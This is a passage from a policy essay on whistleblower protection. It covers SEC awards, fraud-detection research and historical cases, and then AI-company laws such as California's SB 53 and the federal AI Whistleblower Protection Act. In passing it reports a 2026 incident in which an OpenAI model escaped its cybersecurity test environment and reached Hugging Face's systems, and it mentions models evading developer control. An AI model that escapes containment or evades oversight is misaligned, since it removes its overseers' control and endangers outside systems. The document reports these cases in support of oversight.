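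Supporters of rewards have the opposite worry. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warnings that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps denying awards. The SEC refused 275 claimants in 2025, but that doesn't show it was unfair, because people can apply even if investigators never used their information. Total awards fell from over $255 million in 2024 to just over $60 million in 2025. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the 2024 total included about $98 million for two people, which accounts for about half of the fall. Such uneven payments make it hard for someone in Nina's position to estimate what she might receive.

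### How sure must a reporter be?

Nina can't know whether the engineers had a good reason to change the log. If the law protected only correct reports, she would risk her job by reporting the change.

The SEC protects whistleblowers who have a "reasonable belief" that they are reporting a possible violation. The whistleblower must sincerely believe it, and a similar employee must have been able to reasonably believe it too. The EU also requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true, and it requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a looser standard in Illinois, where the law protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger.

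If the law requires only good faith, an honest employee doesn't have to predict what a judge will find reasonable. But accusations hurt people, which is a reason to require reasonableness as well. An employee who sincerely thinks that every repeated test is fraud could put innocent colleagues under investigation for months. Requiring reasonableness is a modest demand if courts judge it by what the employee could see at the time.

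### Contracts and trade secrets

Most evidence of wrongdoing inside a company is confidential, and Nina probably signed an agreement not to disclose it. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that the uncertainty alone can keep people quiet. In the EU, no contract can waive the directive's protections. Nina may disclose what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach, including trade secrets. The directive doesn't excuse her, however, if she committed a crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

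Companies have a legitimate objection to very broad whistleblower protection. LawAI observes that if the law protected every disclosure, a competitor could obtain a company's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous technology could also help people misuse it.

Limiting who receives the information answers much of this objection, since a regulator can read Halden's design files without passing them to competitors. The European Union directive forbids authorities to use trade secrets for anything beyond following up the report. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids.

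## How much wrongdoing do whistleblowers bring to light?

Researchers can't count wrongdoing that stays hidden, so they mostly start with frauds that came to light and ask who exposed them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identifies who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases come mainly from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that a judge dismissed or that settled for small sums.

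Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists, industry regulators and investors betting against the company exposed many of the others. In a 2007 draft with slightly different figures, Dyck and colleagues calculated that people with an explicit duty to detect fraud caught 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

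These are shares of the frauds that surfaced. The same three economists later estimated how many never surface, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems Andersen had missed. The clients had not been unusually dishonest before, so the extra frauds that emerged among them suggest how much fraud normally stays hidden. The economists concluded that only about a third of large corporate frauds come to light. If employees expose 17% of that third, they expose about 6% of all large frauds.

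That 6% is only a rough guide because it combines two uncertain numbers. It could be too low, because a journalist's source may have been an employee who stayed anonymous, and some employees persuade their company to stop a fraud before anyone sues. But it is a much better answer to the question than the 17%.

### Do rewards produce better reports?

Dyck and colleagues also compared industries. Health care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often bring a reward suit under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in industries where such suits were not available. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. But health care differs in other ways, since many clerks and nurses see a false bill, while only a few accountants may see a false balance sheet.

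Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided this problem by studying only suits under the False Claims Act. Some appeals courts issued decisions that made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers, while the law elsewhere stayed the same. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger percentage of them. If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, the government should have joined a smaller percentage. This is probably the best evidence that rewards bring in useful information as well as more lawsuits.

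An earlier draft of this work, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), gives critics of rewards some support. It found that only 30% of the suits settled and that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of those who skipped the internal channel may therefore have been right to distrust it.

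Rewards can also save money by discouraging other frauds. By one estimate, whistleblower suits over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, brought in $1.9 billion in settlements and saved nearly $19 billion through deterrence. In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, Stephen Kohn (2024), a lawyer who represents whistleblowers for a living, argues that making it financially rational to report "radically increases" both detection and deterrence. The evidence that rewards increase both is stronger than the evidence that the increase is so large.

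### Tips and hotlines inside companies

The most quoted figure on whistleblowing comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate fraud professionally. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members described from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all cases (0.43 × 0.55). In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also uncovered 43% of cases, more than three times the share found by the next most common method.

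The ACFE's cases are not a random sample of fraud. Examiners choose whether to answer the survey, and companies often hire them because somebody has already sent a tip, which could inflate the percentage. In most of these frauds, the employer is the victim, as when a manager approves invoices from a fake supplier. The company wants to catch that manager, but it has much less reason to welcome a report that its own product is unsafe, so the 43% is weak evidence of how often such reports succeed.

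In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that used their reporting systems more tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later, even though more reports might seem to be a sign of a worse company. A company whose use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

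This result does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines more were also typically older and more profitable, according to an article by Stubben and Welch republished by NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline company that supplied the data. Managers who encourage reports may simply run better companies. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as success. Many executive teams told the researchers that their goal was zero reports, but a company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

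In a 2017 paper, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the US Labor Department, and compared them with other companies before and after the complaint. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. Some might have improved anyway, since companies tend to attract complaints when their conduct is at its worst. But if the effect is real, a report can improve a company's conduct even if no regulator brings a case.

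### Twenty-six thousand tips a year

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the financial year that ended in September 2026, and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. The table combines figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2023* (2023). Standalone cases are new enforcement actions, excluding those that follow automatically from an earlier judgment or a missed filing.

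| Financial year | Tips | People given awards | Total awards | Tips per person given an award | Standalone cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | 260 | 501 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | 510 | 431 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | 560 | 303 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | 400 | 235 |

In 2026 the SEC made one award for every 400 tips. Awards lag behind tips, so it might be fairer to compare them with the roughly 12,300 tips of 2022, which would give about one award for every 190 tips. Two people also distorted the count by sending about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, after sending over 14,000 the year before.

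A tip can be true and useful even if, like 399 in 400, it earns no award. The penalty may be too small to qualify, or investigators may already have known about the wrongdoing. The number of cases the SEC can bring also limits the number of awards. Even if every standalone case in 2026 had begun with a different tip, fewer than 1% of that year's tips would have led to one. Between 2023 and 2026, tips rose by 44% and standalone cases fell by 53%, so an honest whistleblower's odds of an award would have worsened even if the tips were just as good. FinCEN has a similar problem with suspicious activity reports.

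Reviewing tips may soon get harder. Whistleblowers' lawyers told Law360 that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually become "compelling" cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The SEC has created an office that uses AI to review documents and detect anomalies, which could help if the office also uses it on tips.

Awards are a clearer measure of what good tips contribute. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports that 27 of the 47 award recipients prompted the agency to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 significantly helped with one that was already open. About 62% of the recipients were insiders.

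According to the SEC (2022), cases that used whistleblowers' information had led to orders for more than $6.3 billion by September 2022, and over $1.5 billion of that had been or was due to be returned to investors. Awards are 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the $158 million in awards for 2026 implies collections of about $530 million to $1.6 billion, some of which were made in earlier years or by other agencies. For comparison, the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in all its 2026 cases.

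Most recipients get far less than the average. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted $88 million in awards by early August, nearly 90% of it for three people. Fourteen others each received less than $500,000, which would not make up for the career that an engineer like Nina might lose. Contrary to the title, the average was not a historic low. By Wang's own figures it was about $3.3 million, well above the $1.25 million of 2025.

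### Two warnings that reached the right people

A whistleblower's report achieves nothing if its recipient does not check it. In 1999, a Boston investment firm asked Harry Markopolos, who worked there on options, to copy the strategy of Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager with remarkably steady returns. Markopolos soon concluded that the returns were impossible. Madoff claimed to protect his clients' shares with stock index options, but there were not enough of those options on the market for a fund of his size. He had also reported only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years.

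Markopolos took this analysis to the SEC in 2000 and went back several times over the next eight years. His 2005 memo, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about thirty red flags. The SEC opened an investigation and questioned Madoff in 2006. Its inspector general later found that staff had caught him in contradictions but had never verified his trades with an independent party. Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that would have held the shares, and expected a call there to expose him. He stayed in business until December 2008, when clients asked for more money than he had. They lost well over $15 billion of what they had paid in.

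Markopolos was an outsider working from public documents and marketing material, not a whistleblower in the usual sense. Several of Madoff's employees knew far more, but they were taking part in the fraud. The SEC's reward programme, which did not exist at the time, now also pays outsiders for original analysis. A reward would have given Markopolos another reason to write his memos, but he was already writing them. The SEC needed someone who understood options and was willing to make a phone call to check his claims.

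The engineers and managers who were warned about the space shuttle Challenger had every technical skill they needed. Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned a vice president in writing that the rubber seals in the rocket joints could fail and kill the crew. On 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast, he and his colleagues recommended against launching the next morning. Officials at NASA, Thiokol's most important customer for the boosters, objected strongly. Thiokol's managers talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven on board died.

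The engineers had not presented their evidence well. They focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, and some of that damage had occurred in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had shown seal damage, compared with all four of the colder flights. Boisjoly was right about the danger, but someone who received his warning and wanted to launch could tell himself the data were inconclusive. A good channel therefore needs someone who will ask for the missing data and has no stake in the answer.

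### How often do reporters suffer?

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees named in their fraud cases said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The researchers concluded that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" unless they can bring a reward suit (quoted in Business Ethics, *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010).

The 82% is too high for everyone who reports, because it covers only people who exposed a major fraud and were publicly named, not those who reported a small problem to a sensible manager. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. In surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit group, the share of people reporting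 misconduct who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. Employers' behaviour probably did not worsen that much in three years, so the results may depend heavily on who responds and what they count as retaliation. Being left out of meetings, for example, is much more common than dismissal and harder to prove.

All these figures rely on employees' own accounts, and some employees will blame their report for a dismissal that had other causes. Official cases are an even worse measure of retaliation. From the start of its programme in 2011 to September 2024, the SEC brought only five actions for retaliation and 32 for obstructing reports, for example through contracts that stopped people from contacting the agency. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, so the number of SEC actions doesn't show how often employers retaliate.

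Money makes up for some of this harm. In their 2019 draft, Heese and colleagues judged that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act seemed adequately compensated on average. But that does little for someone whose suit fails, and 70% of the suits in their sample did not settle.

### Insiders in weapons programmes

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes that outside governments had failed to understand for years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them.

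In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership and inspected several sites in 1991. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. The same fermenters can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, so an insider who knew what the equipment was for was more useful than another satellite photograph.

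Whistleblowers who stayed within reach of their government faced serious consequences. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in the Russian press in 1992 that his institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while Russia was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, and he served 18 years in prison, more than half of them in solitary confinement.

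Secrecy law takes away much of the protection Nina would otherwise have. American employees with security clearances can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. They have no such protection if they go to a newspaper, and the Espionage Act, which punishes leaks of defence secrets, has no public-interest exception. The EU's whistleblower directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. So if the government itself has approved the programme, an insider may have no one they can safely tell outside the state that runs it.

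Strict secrecy makes sense here, since a full description of a nerve agent could help someone make it, but it also makes false reports harder to catch. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials had not interviewed him, but the United States used his account in 2003 to argue for invading Iraq. Inspectors found no such laboratories, and he later admitted he had made the story up.

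## Are people inside AI companies able to report dangers?

An employee who finds that an AI company is breaking the law has roughly the same protection as Nina, the engineer with the altered test log, but one who finds a danger that no law forbids may have none. LawAI gives the example of a tester who discovers that a model can help someone make a biological weapon if they make a small effort to get around its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and the release breaks no law, it may be free to fire the tester for warning the government, because California's general whistleblower law protects only people who report violations.

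That law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, matters more than any other because most developers of leading models have their headquarters in California. No federal law protects whistleblowers across the private sector. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers, and some of those laws cover dangers even when no rule has been broken. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by government employees. Courts sometimes let other employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but LawAI points out that even a lawyer often can't predict when.

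### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from disclosing confidential information or criticising the company. The ban on criticism covered even facts that were already public. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused the terms. Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, while *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. He risked the money to be able to warn the public about the technology he had helped to build. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave them out of future contracts, but the law that had allowed them did not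 change.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed.

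Lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations to the agency. The SEC does not oversee AI safety, but it had a rule about silencing agreements and no AI regulator did. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have protected only reports about securities law, which would not help the tester in LawAI's example.

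### What California protects

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold has the same weakness as the compute thresholds for cloud customers, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. But once a company qualifies, the whistleblower chapter also covers dangers from its smaller general-purpose models.

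However, many of the company's staff do not qualify. The text passed by the California Legislature defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that causes harm or a loss of control that injures someone. A biosecurity tester is clearly covered, but an engineer who works on the billing system and happens to see the test results probably isn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

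A covered employee may report two kinds of information if there is reasonable cause to believe it. One is a breach of SB 53 itself. The other is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

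- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester in LawAI's example would now be protected. But LawAI also imagines a model that gives excellent advice on bombing crowds with ordinary explosives, a danger that is not on the list. Gantt's example is a chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. Thousands of people might suffer, but not in a single incident or in one of the listed ways.

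The Act probably does more for ordinary staff through the new duties it places on companies. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that section 1102.5 protects every employee in California who reports a breach of these duties. If the framework promises a biosecurity test before each release and the company skips one, a billing engineer who reports it to a government agency is protected. How much this helps depends on what the company promised, since a vague framework is hard to break and gives employees little to report.

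Covered employees can take their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but the list doesn't include the press. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The Act doesn't say who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to the executives or lawyers whom Ganz and Koch want to keep out of it.

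SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from even entering into an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. But OpenAI could have complied by adding an exception for reports to managers and the authorities, while still banning public criticism. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, so SB 53 would not have solved his problem.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover legal fees after winning. The law also adopts the two-step test that Ganz and Koch recommend for proving retaliation. It fines companies up to $1 million per violation for offenses such as making false statements or failing to follow their own frameworks, but these fines do not apply to retaliation.

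The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the Act. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, there may be nothing to enforce, although the Attorney General can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Ganz and Koch think that giving an agency the power to act on reports is as important as protecting the people who make them. California has done the second, which is easier, but only part of the first.

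### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has no whistleblower section. An earlier version had one that covered contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the removal to the final round of changes, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that lawmakers had cut the protections in a previous amendment.

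The loss matters less than it would in most states, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports of dangers to public health and safety. Ganz and Koch recommend that law as a model. An employee in New York who reported Gantt's chatbot would probably be better protected than a safety tester in San Francisco.

The European Union mostly avoids the gap by making it illegal to neglect serious dangers. Its AI Act imposes safety requirements on developers whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, unless the EU's AI Office gives them a waiver. An employee who reports that a company is ignoring a severe risk may therefore be reporting a violation of the law. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to such reports. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026.

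Most of the people who train the leading models work in California, under American contracts. They have to rely on a promise in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Meta did not sign the code. A fired engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't use the code to get their job back, but the European Commission could consider the broken promise when judging whether the company was complying with the AI Act.

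The AI Office also opened an online tool for whistleblowers before the legal protections began. Reports go to a regulator that can ask a company for information and access to its models. The tool is therefore useful even to people the directive doesn't protect, though they report at their own risk.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of any business, whether or not it develops AI, when they report certain kinds of problem.

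An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. An engineer who found that too many people could copy a model's weights would not have to show that anyone had copied them.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The first category covers any federal violation committed "during" the development or use of AI, which, read literally, might include failing to pay overtime on an AI project.

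The second half of the definition closes much of the gap. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Even a member of the safety staff would have been protected under SB 53 only with reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or a breach of the Act. The federal bill would also protect warnings about a smaller danger, if that danger was substantial and specific.

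The bill would protect reports to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs, though the bill offers no reward for reporting. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

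The bill has not become law, though 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to back it, according to Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure saves a lot of time, but any one member can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

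A second proposal, the Great American AI Act, could reduce protection as well as add to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that its whistleblower provisions share the main features of Grassley's bill, including protection for people who are reasonably mistaken, but they consider Grassley's version stronger. The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to a different House committee from most of the others.

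The package would also replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, with federal rules. If this removed SB 53's whistleblower chapter, employees would depend entirely on what Congress put in its place. Even if the chapter survived, the state safety duties would be gone, so employees could no longer report a company for breaking them.

### Who would still be unprotected?

The table compares the American laws and the Senate bill for five people who take reasonable concerns to California's Attorney General.

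| Report | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | California's general law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biosecurity tester reports the lawful release of a model that helps make biological weapons | Protected | Not protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| A billing engineer reports the same release | Probably not protected | Not protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
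| A biosecurity tester reports a chatbot that contributes to psychosis | Not protected | Not protected unless a law was broken | Probably protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| A billing engineer reports that the company skipped a test its framework required | Probably not protected | Protected | Not protected unless there is also a serious danger or a federal violation |
| An outside evaluator reports that the company hid bad test results | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

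The fourth case shows a gap in the federal bill, which covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, although states have written most of the AI safety rules. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose extending the bill to breaches of state AI laws. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection, produced the amendments with a partner think tank. The change would do little for staff in California, where state law already protects them, but it would help their colleagues in states with weaker laws.

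Outside evaluators are in a worse position. AI developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, and an evaluator may be the first to notice that a company has published only the flattering results. But the federal bill protects people only from whoever pays them for their work. The evaluator works for the testing organisation, which the developer may not pay either, so the bill probably gives the evaluator no claim against the developer.

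Congress has fixed a similar problem before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later added subsidiaries to the law. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would cover most formal evaluations but not researchers who test a public model without an invitation. A developer can close these researchers' accounts, sometimes with good reason, because they may have broken its terms of service.

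Safety staff have a different difficulty, because reporting dangers is their job. A company could argue that a tester who wrote an alarming memo was doing assigned work, not whistleblowing. Chuck Grassley's office describes American court decisions that make it harder for federal employees to prove retaliation if they reported a problem as part of their duties.

California's general whistleblower law explicitly protects reports that employees make as part of their job duties. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't address such reports, but it covers only employees who are responsible for dealing with risk. Excluding reports made as part of their duties would leave almost nobody protected, so a court would probably read the chapter to include them. The federal bill covers reports to supervisors but doesn't address job duties either, an omission that one added sentence would fix.

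Foreign employees on work visas can lose their right to stay in the country as well as their job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Under the federal bill, the same worker might have to wait 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while a complaint is pending. They would require documentary evidence of both the report and the employer's response, which could discourage people about to lose a visa from filing weak complaints to stay.

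The bill also leaves unclear whether double back pay includes equity. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for a year. If a court counts only the cash, double back pay comes to $557,000, which is no more than the engineer would have earned by working. If the court counts the shares too, the engineer receives $1,114,000. Gitau and colleagues think courts might well include equity, but they cite a recent case in which a court held that stock options are not wages. They want Congress to mention equity by name.

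The bill makes a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but still lets companies ask people to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad agreements discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them. The SEC's rule is stricter because the agency can punish a company just for imposing such an agreement. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought a record number of these cases, including one with an $18 million penalty.

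### Channels inside the companies

The EU's code requires signatories to maintain channels for raising concerns and to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. Outsiders can use a published policy to check, for instance, whether contractors can use a channel and whether executives can read complaints about themselves.

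It is much harder to find out whether anyone uses these channels or what happens to the people who do. SB 53 requires large developers to share internal reports with their directors, but not with the public. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. This information will cover only reports that reached the state, so a low number would not prove that the companies had no problems.

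In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had committed sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies this. The timing is suspicious, but a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the internal evidence.

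Her legal position would depend heavily on what she had reported. A dismissal "within weeks" of a protected report would normally trigger California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. But the state's general law protects an objection to a risky launch only if she reasonably believed the company was breaking a rule, and child-safety concerns would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The federal bill might have covered her, since harm to children could be a substantial and specific danger to public health.

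### Secrets, vague standards and ordinary disagreements

Employers' worry about trade secrets is especially serious in AI, where a single report could reveal information worth billions of dollars. SB 53 and the federal bill address this partly by protecting reports made to the authorities or within the company, but not those made to the press. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Attorney General must consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on.

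Security officials could still worry about who receives the reports. The federal bill would protect an engineer who described a weakness in a developer's defences to any member of Congress or any regulator, and many of their offices are not equipped to protect such information from foreign spies. LawAI suggests creating a single office with experience of handling sensitive AI information. Making that office the only protected route would keep secrets safest, but whistleblowers would have no other protected route if it ignored them. It might be better to make the office the default for technical details and still let people tell Congress that a problem exists.

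Employees also need to know they won't be sued over trade secrets in their reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation against someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law, and a state can't extend it. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting whistleblowers from civil and criminal liability as well as from dismissal.

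Advocates disagree about whether the law should ever protect whistleblowers who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but never for disclosing classified information. Ganz and Koch's guide, published the same month, advises against protecting public disclosure in American law, although both also helped write the amendments. I think the guide's approach is safer for technical details, such as how to bypass a safeguard, but it is harder to justify for a bare warning that a company has released a dangerous model, which would help an attacker very little.

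Employers can also complain that they won't know in advance what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". Supporters of the phrase reply that courts have interpreted it for decades in cases about government employees. Those rulings help somewhat, but few of them can have involved anything like a worrying score on a biosecurity test. SB 53's figures look more precise, but an employee can't easily judge whether a model might contribute to more than 50 serious injuries.

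The federal bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" creates more serious uncertainty, and Gitau and colleagues want to delete it. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response as a defence. The phrase is useful because it keeps people from reporting a danger that the company is already fixing. But employees often can't see what managers are doing about a problem, and under this wording they bear the risk of misjudging it.

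The objection about ordinary disagreements is harder to answer. Safety staff often argue with product teams about whether a model is ready, and somebody has to decide. If every objection counted as a protected report, a company might hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once opposed a launch. The 90-day presumption could make this worse. A tester who wrote a memo about a serious danger every month would always have a report from the past 90 days, so any dismissal would be presumed retaliatory until the company proved otherwise.

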